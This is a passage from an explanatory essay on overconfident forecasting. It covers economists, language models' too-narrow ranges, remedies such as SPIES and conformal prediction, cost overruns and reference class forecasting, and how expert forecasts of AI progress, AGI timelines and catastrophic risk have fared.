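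Economists are similarly overconfident in the Philadelphia Fed's Survey of Professional Forecasters. Each quarter, they divide their probability among several ranges for economic growth and other indicators. Campbell and Moore studied 16,559 of these forecasts, made since 1968. According to The Irish Times' *Professional forecasters can't forecast* (2024), the economists were 53% confident on average and were right 23% of the time. When they were completely certain, they were right only two-thirds of the time.

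Liberty Street Economics, the blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, reports a more favourable result from the same survey. The economists' stated uncertainty matched the size of their errors on average for forecasts up to a year ahead, but not for longer ones. The economists may therefore be fairly realistic about the next few quarters and overprecise about what comes later.

### Language models

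AI language models can also give ranges that are much too narrow. *LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) introduced FermiEval, a test made up of rough estimation questions, such as how many pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania. Each answer is a power of ten (10¹³ for the pennies). The models' 99% ranges contained the answer only 65% of the time on average.

Asking for more confidence hardly changed how often the ranges contained the true answer. For OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, coverage was 63% for the 90% ranges, 59% for the 95% ranges and 64% for the 99% ranges. Epstein and colleagues suggest that a model behaves as if its ranges were based on only part of the distribution of possible answers. If that part holds 65% of the probability, a 90% range within it covers 0.90 × 65% = 59% of the full distribution, and a 99% range covers 64%. This resembles the naive sampling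 account of why people's ranges are too narrow, in which the extreme cases never come to mind.

The main tests used small, cheap models from 2024 and 2025, so the figures may not hold for stronger ones. Michael and colleagues found that reasoning models were well calibrated on life expectancy, but their questions supplied the ranges. This makes the task easier for people and may do so for models.

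### How much wider the ranges should be

Coverage gives a rough idea of how much wider a set of ranges should have been. If errors follow a normal distribution and the ranges have the right centre, a range that contains the truth 90% of the time extends 1.645 standard deviations to each side, and one that contains it 50% of the time extends 0.674. Someone whose 90% ranges contain the truth half the time should therefore make them about 2.4 times as wide (1.645/0.674).

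For the finance chiefs, the same calculation gives 1.282/0.472, or about 2.7. The actual spread of returns was 2.9 times as wide as their average range, so the approximation is close here.

It works less well when extreme outcomes are more common than the normal distribution implies. For example, going from 50% to 90% coverage requires ranges 3.1 times as wide under the fat-tailed Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, compared with 2.4 times under the normal distribution.

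A consistently wrong centre causes a different problem. Suppose someone's estimates are always 1.5 standard deviations too low. They can still reach 90% coverage by widening their ranges, but the ranges must be about 70% wider than correctly centred ones, and most of the extra width will be on the low side, where it isn't needed. It would be better to raise the estimates first.

### What helps

The oldest remedy is to consider the opposite. *A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment* (Haran, Moore and Morewedge, 2010) describes a 1980 study in which people became less confident in their answers after thinking of evidence against them. The study used two-choice questions, so it didn't measure how much the technique would widen a range. Asking for the two ends of a range separately may work in a similar way, but the benefit is unreliable. It was 18 points in Soll and Klayman's comparison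 and zero when Haran and colleagues tried it.

Haran and colleagues proposed a method called SPIES (Subjective Probability Interval Estimates). The forecaster sees every possible outcome, divided into bins, and gives each bin a probability so that the total is 100%. A computer starts with the most likely bin and adds neighbouring ones until their probabilities total 90%. In three experiments, these ranges contained the true answer much more often than the 90% ranges that people stated directly.

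| What people estimated | Coverage of stated ranges | Coverage with SPIES |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature in Pittsburgh in a month's time | 74% | 88% |
| Temperature in Washington in a month's time | 29% | 74% |
| Years in which US presidents were first elected | 54% | 77% |

The questions about presidents provide the best evidence, because each temperature experiment depends on the weather on a few similar days. SPIES doubled the average width of the ranges for these questions, from 18 to 36 years. Under the normal approximation, this should have raised coverage from 54% to about 86%, but coverage reached only 77%. That is a reason not to rely too heavily on the multipliers above.

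Hu and Simmons doubt that SPIES makes people less confident. They suspect that some people put a little probability in every bin because the form makes them think they should, which would widen the computed range without changing what they believe. In ten experiments, they asked people for a prediction, had some of them fill in the bins, and then asked everyone how likely the prediction was to be close. Filling in the bins usually raised confidence and never reliably lowered it. In one experiment, football fans gave their predictions of a team's score an average 60.5% chance of being within five points, but only 37.7% were. Fans who had filled in the bins put the chance about 4 percentage points higher than those who had neither filled in the bins nor given a range.

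Haran and colleagues also found that people gave wider ordinary ranges after practising with SPIES, but Hu and Simmons could not replicate this. SPIES seems useful for getting a range with good coverage, but it probably won't make forecasters less overconfident when they stop using it. Bins don't guarantee good coverage either, since the professional economists already use them and their coverage is still poor.

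Another method lets people choose a range and then asks how sure they are of it. *How To Survey Confidence* cites a study of experts in which 80% ranges produced this way contained the true value 68.1% of the time. That is still too low, but much better than the finance chiefs' result.

Training helps somewhat. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) found that less than an hour of training improved Brier scores by 6% to 11% in a four-year series of geopolitical forecasting tournaments. Those forecasts were probabilities of events, so the benefit for ranges could be larger or smaller. Feedback alone may be too weak, since Mannes and Moore eliminated overprecision in their temperature game only when they exaggerated people's errors by a factor of 2.5.

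Statistical recalibration widens ranges without requiring the forecaster to improve. Epstein and colleagues took questions with known answers and measured how far each answer fell outside the model's range. They then widened all new ranges by an amount that would have captured nearly all the earlier answers. With 500 earlier questions and a target of 99%, for example, each end of the range moves outward by the fifth-largest miss. The widened ranges contained about 99% of the answers.

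The method, called conformal prediction, works for any forecaster with a long enough record. Reference class forecasting applies a similar idea to large projects. Conformal prediction depends on the new questions resembling the old ones, so coverage can fall short again if the kind of question changes.

### Why useless width must cost something

Coverage alone is a poor target because anyone can achieve it. A forecaster could give absurdly wide ranges nine times out of ten and an absurdly narrow one the tenth time, and end up with 90% coverage without knowing anything. A good scoring rule therefore has to penalise width as well as misses. FermiEval uses the Winkler score, in which lower is better. For a 90% range it is:

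Score = width of the range + 20 × distance by which the truth falls outside it

If a range is 10 units wide and misses by 1, it scores 10 + 20 = 30. A range 14 units wide that contains the truth scores 14. A range 1,000 units wide will almost never miss, but it scores 1,000.

With a multiplier of 20, forecasters score best by giving their honest 90% range. Raising the top of the range by one small unit always adds 1 to the penalty but removes 20 if the truth lies above the top, so it is worth doing as long as the chance of that is more than 1 in 20. The best range therefore leaves 5% of the probability above it and, by the same reasoning, 5% below it, with 90% inside. For a 99% range the multiplier is 200, because only 0.5% should remain on each side.

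By this measure, recalibration made the language models' ranges more useful, as well as more likely to contain the true value. GPT-4o mini's average score for 99% ranges fell from 238 to 109, because avoiding misses lowered the score far more than widening the ranges raised it.

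## What past errors imply for forecasts of large projects and of AI

Large building projects usually cost more than their planners forecast. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) reports average cost overruns, after inflation, of 44.7% for railways, 33.8% for bridges and tunnels, and 20.4% for roads. New railways also carried, on average, 51.4% fewer passengers than forecast. Cost forecasts had not improved in 70 years.

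Flyvbjerg, a Danish planning researcher, argues that poor data and poor models can't explain this. If they did, cost estimates would be too high about as often as too low, and the errors would shrink as forecasters learned. He blames optimism bias, which is an honest mistake and a form of overestimation. He also blames strategic misrepresentation, in which promoters lie by understating costs and overstating benefits so that their project gets funded instead of a rival's.

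Honest overconfidence and deliberate misrepresentation produce the same kind of forecast but need different remedies. Honest forecasters will welcome a more accurate method. But a city that corrects its estimates may lose funding to cities that don't, so Flyvbjerg also wants independent reviews and penalties for misleading forecasts.

### Correcting a forecast with past projects

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman was once on a team writing a school curriculum in Israel. Its members guessed that the work would take 18 to 30 months. Someone then asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had done. The expert replied that about 40% had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years. The team carried on anyway and took eight years.

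In reference class forecasting, the forecaster finds a group of similar finished projects (the reference class), works out how far each one overran, and uses those overruns to adjust the new estimate.

The British government adopted the method in 2004, and consultants soon applied it to a planned tram line in Edinburgh. The promoters had estimated a base cost of £255 million and added 25% for contingencies and optimism, for a total of about £320 million. According to the official figures for rail projects, a budget needed an uplift of 40% to have an even chance of being enough, and 57% to have an 80% chance:

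Even chance: £255 million × 1.40 = £357 million

80% chance: £255 million × 1.57 = £400 million

The first line corrects the centre of the forecast, and the second corrects its width by showing how much higher the cost could easily be.

These numbers depend heavily on the reference class. The 2004 rail figures came from 46 projects. The UK government's *Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals* (2020) used 355, and much larger samples of other projects.

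| Type of project | Median cost overrun | 80th percentile | Median delay | 80th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rail | 19% | 60% | 20% | 61% |
| Roads | 16% | 47% | 11% | 57% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 20% | 62% | 4% | 40% |
| IT | 0% | 50% | 0% | 58% |

With the new rail figures, the Edinburgh estimates become £303 million and £408 million. The central estimate is lower and the range is wider, and the promoters' £320 million now looks slightly more likely than not to be enough. The median overrun for IT projects is zero, but one in five overran by more than 50%.

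The table covers estimates made at the time of the decision to build. For rail projects at the earliest planning stage, the median overrun is still 19%, but the 80th percentile is 121%. This suggests planning reduces the risk of a very large overrun but not the size of the typical one. The early figures look rough, though, because the 80th percentile is exactly 61 points higher than in the table for rail, roads, bridges and buildings alike. The analysts seem to have applied one adjustment to all of them.

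The Department for Transport also warns against reading a 20% uplift as proof that planners underforecast costs by 20%. The overruns are measured against estimates without a contingency allowance, and planners usually add one.

Some evidence supports the method. The 2020 update cites a study of 56 construction projects in which the method beat two standard forecasting techniques. But the consultancy that wrote the update maintains a database that grew out of Flyvbjerg's, so it isn't neutral. The consultancy recommends a class of at least 20 to 30 projects and says the method does better than others only when those projects are truly similar to the new one.

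### The dispute over causes

Flyvbjerg's explanation of overruns is much more controversial than the overruns themselves. In *Debunking fake news in a post-truth era* (2018), Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui argue that explaining overruns as either errors or lies is a false dichotomy that ignores how governments procure infrastructure. Flyvbjerg and colleagues replied in *Five things you should know about cost overrun* (2018) that the root cause is behavioural bias, not changes of scope or complexity. They accused the critics of mixing inconsistent baselines and leaving out valid data.

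Love, Ika and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2019), in *On de-bunking ‘fake news’ in a post truth era*, answered that the evidence for bias is an artefact of the methods used. Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues (2019), in *On de-bunking “Fake News” in the post-truth era*, complained that the critics had ignored 13 of the 14 statistical errors they were accused of. The remaining error was using the standard deviation to measure uncertainty, which is misleading when large overruns are much more common than large savings.

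The charge of a false dichotomy is partly unfair, since Flyvbjerg says that optimism and lying often coexist. But the critics have reason to question the causes, because one-sided errors don't prove bias. Changes of scope also tend to add costs, and even unbiased estimates would produce overruns if governments tended to approve the projects that looked cheapest.

Forecasters need to know at what stage of planning past estimates were made more than they need to know why those projects overran. An uplift, which raises a new estimate in line with past overruns, works whatever caused the overruns, as long as the same causes still apply. It fails if the new estimate comes from a different stage of planning than the old ones did.

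### How forecasts of AI have turned out

Nobody has a reference class of finished projects to build human-level AI. There is, however, a growing record of AI forecasts with known outcomes.

In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked 169 people for forecasts about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and other topics. Some were experts in these fields, and others were superforecasters, people selected for their accuracy in earlier tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they assigned to four AI results that later occurred.

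| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU (questions on many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If the four results were independent, the superforecasters' probability of all four happening would be the product of the individual probabilities, or about 1 in 32,000. A forecaster who sees something that unlikely happen should conclude that their probabilities were wrong.

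But the results were not independent, because the same advances in language models contributed to all four. If AI could win gold only when progress was fast enough to produce the other three results too, the chance of all four would equal the chance of the gold medal, 2.3%. It can't be higher, because four events can't all happen more often than the least likely of them. The superforecasters' true joint probability lies between 2.3% and the figure that assumes independence. They clearly did badly, but their four misses may reflect one large error rather than four separate ones.

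Both groups greatly overestimated progress in making cheap green hydrogen and in capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general.

Forecasts were more accurate in a survey that AI Digest ran around the start of 2025. The research group Epoch AI analysed 421 people's forecasts for the end of that year. Most respondents had come through AI Digest's posts on X and its monthly newsletter, and half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030.

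| Question | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking) | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.625% |

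The forecasts covered only a year, which made them easier to get right. People who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later, so the survey doesn't show which group is right about the longer term.

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd scored his own 2025 forecasts for the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Three of five intervals contained the outcome or seemed on course to. In the other two, Todd greatly underestimated progress. He expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, for example, but it had reached 94% by September.

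Whether three hits out of five shows overprecision depends on which percentiles Todd's intervals covered. Forecasters in LEAP give 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. If Todd's intervals ran from the 25th to the 75th, they should have contained the outcome half the time, so three out of five is about what a well-calibrated forecaster would get.

### The Millennium Prize forecast

The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a prize for each of seven famous problems, the Millennium Prize Problems. In August and September 2025, LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) asked 277 experts how likely AI was to solve one of these problems or substantially help solve one. Their median forecasts were 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution that its AI had found to one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow.

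The experts look much too pessimistic, but the question counted an AI solution only once the Clay Institute recognized the problem as solved, and the institute waits at least two years after publication. To count by the end of 2027, a solution therefore had to be published by the end of 2025, a few months after the survey. To count by the end of 2030, it had to be published by the end of 2028 and accepted without delay. The only earlier prize came seven years after publication.

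Dan Mayland, a superforecaster interviewed in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, gave a probability of 2% for 2027, because of this rule, and 40% for 2030. The Navier–Stokes solution can't count before September 2028, so his 2% forecast will probably score very well, even though AI produced the solution more than a year before the deadline.

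The rule doesn't explain all of the pessimism. Many experts with low forecasts mentioned it, but others doubted that AI could produce the new ideas such problems require. Todd gave a 7% chance by the end of 2027 and blames a failure to foresee how quickly AI would improve at mathematics. Better evidence of a large error comes from a December 2024 survey, also cited by Todd, of more than 1,000 AI researchers. Their median date for AI solving a major open problem in mathematics was about 2054.

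### Forecasts that came too early

Some well-known forecasts instead overestimated how fast AI would progress. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years and that people should stop training as radiologists. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) reports that the number of American radiologists rose from 30,723 to 36,024 between 2014 and 2023. It also counts two predictions as misses: that by the end of 2025 AI would be smarter than any human, and that by then it would write 90% of code.

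The site had settled only five forecasts by September 2026, and four were misses. It picks the most attention-grabbing predictions, so its results are weak evidence about forecasts in general. It also judged Hinton's forecast by radiologists' employment, but AI could read scans better than radiologists without replacing them.

Todd found that the leaders of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic. Events they predicted would happen in six months tended to take six to 18 months.

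### A wrong centre or a narrow range

A single surprise isn't enough to tell whether a forecaster's median was wrong or their range was too narrow. For example, a forecaster in 2022 might have predicted when an AI would win Olympiad gold using a normal distribution with a median of 2035 and a standard deviation of five years. That forecast gave a 2.3% chance of gold by 2025. Either moving the median to 2030 or doubling the standard deviation would have raised the chance to 16%.

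Many independent outcomes can show whether forecast ranges were centred on the wrong value or were too narrow. Outcomes fall mostly on one side of a range with the wrong centre, and on both sides of a range that is too narrow. The rail projects show both errors, because the typical project overran and some overran enormously.

Most of the forecasts that missed on AI tests and mathematics underestimated progress, which suggests that their central estimates were too late. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a single unexpected burst of progress could push every outcome outside ranges that were well centred but too narrow. But superforecasters in 2022, AI researchers in 2024 and LEAP members in 2025 all expected too little progress, even though the later groups knew about the earlier surprises. Late central estimates explain this pattern better than bad luck does. It is hard to tell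 whether the ranges were also too narrow, because there are few outcomes and most of them were correlated.

### Dates for human-level AI

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports LEAP forecasts from April and May 2026 for artificial general intelligence (AGI). Assuming AGI arrives before 2100, the median expert gave a 25% chance that it arrives by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. The median expert gave an 80% chance that it arrives before 2100 at all, so the unconditional chances for those three dates are roughly 20%, 40% and 60%.

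Under LEAP's demanding definition, AGI must do better than 90% of human professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks, and cost no more than five times as much as they do. Most panel members must also agree that AGI exists.

Other forecasters expect human-level AI much sooner. In the survey that Epoch AI analysed, the median date for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers was 2030. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, forecast AGI in five to ten years, according to AI Forecast Ledger.

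Differences in definition can't explain the two-decade gap between the medians, because machines that did every task better and more cheaply than people would also meet LEAP's standard for performance and cost. Epoch AI notes that the people in the earlier survey were unusually bullish about AI. But the LEAP experts may have been too cautious. They answered before OpenAI published the Navier–Stokes solution. In the same survey, they expected AI's "time horizon" to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, meaning that AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert that long. The time horizon had already passed three hours before the survey closed. In October, Todd wrote that events had moved 70% to 90% as fast as in *AI 2027*, a scenario of especially rapid progress toward AGI.

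One could correct a company leader's forecast in the spirit of reference class forecasting. Suppose the head of an AI company expects AGI in three years. If things that company leaders expect in six months take six to 18 months, multiplying the forecast by the same factor of one to three gives three to nine years, or roughly 2029 to 2035. That is still earlier than the experts' 2039. Neither Flyvbjerg nor Todd makes this calculation, and a correction based on six-month predictions may be wrong for longer ones.

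It is also unclear which past forecasts are the right comparison. Forecasts of AI test scores have mostly predicted progress later than it came, while several famous forecasts about jobs predicted change too early. LEAP's definition concerns the tasks that make up jobs, so forecasts that use it have something in common with both groups.

### When the argument itself may be wrong

Estimates of catastrophic risk raise a further problem, because there may be no earlier catastrophes to learn from. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, consider a safety report that puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion. That number assumes that the report's argument is sound. Let X be the disaster and A the argument being sound. Since the argument is either sound or not, the full probability is:

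P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

Suppose the argument has a 1-in-1,000 chance of a serious flaw, and the risk of disaster is 1 in 1,000 if it is flawed. Then:

P(X) = (10⁻⁹ × 0.999) + (10⁻³ × 10⁻³) ≈ 10⁻⁶

The risk is about a thousand times higher than the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

A 1-in-1,000 chance of a flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones do. They also describe a flaw in the safety case for an American particle collider. The case relied partly on the fact that cosmic rays had not destroyed the Earth, but if they had, nobody would be here to observe it. The collider ran for five years before anyone corrected the flaw.

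The risk if the argument is flawed is much harder to defend, and Ord and colleagues admit that they have very little idea what it should be for a collider. With the other two numbers fixed, the answer depends almost entirely on it:

| Risk if the argument is flawed | Overall risk |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | about 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in a million |
| 1 in a million | about 1 in 500 million |
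| 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion |

So the objection that this figure is arbitrary undermines one in a million as an estimate, but it doesn't justify one in a billion. Defending one in a billion requires a reason to think that the risk would be below about one in a million even if the argument failed. A second, independent safety argument could provide such a reason. For dropping a pencil, the reason is that nobody can think of any way it could destroy the world, and not dropping it seems just as likely to do so.

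*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) notes that estimates of AI risk are much larger. For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP members how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert gave a 1% chance by 2030 and 10% by 2100 if AI progresses rapidly, and 0.08% and 2% if it progresses slowly.

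Ord and colleagues wrote about colliders, so applying their formula to these figures is an extrapolation. A 1-in-1,000 chance of a flaw would barely change an estimate of 10%. But arguments about AI are much less secure than arguments in physics. If there is an even chance that the reasoning behind the 10% is wrong, the total risk is 5% plus half the risk if the reasoning is wrong, so the total could be anywhere from 5% to 55%. Doubt about the reasoning can therefore lower the estimate as well as raise it. The experts may also have already allowed for such doubt, in which case correcting for it would count it twice.

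Past accuracy doesn't show whose estimate of long-term risk to trust. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the short-term questions and how much long-term risk they expected.
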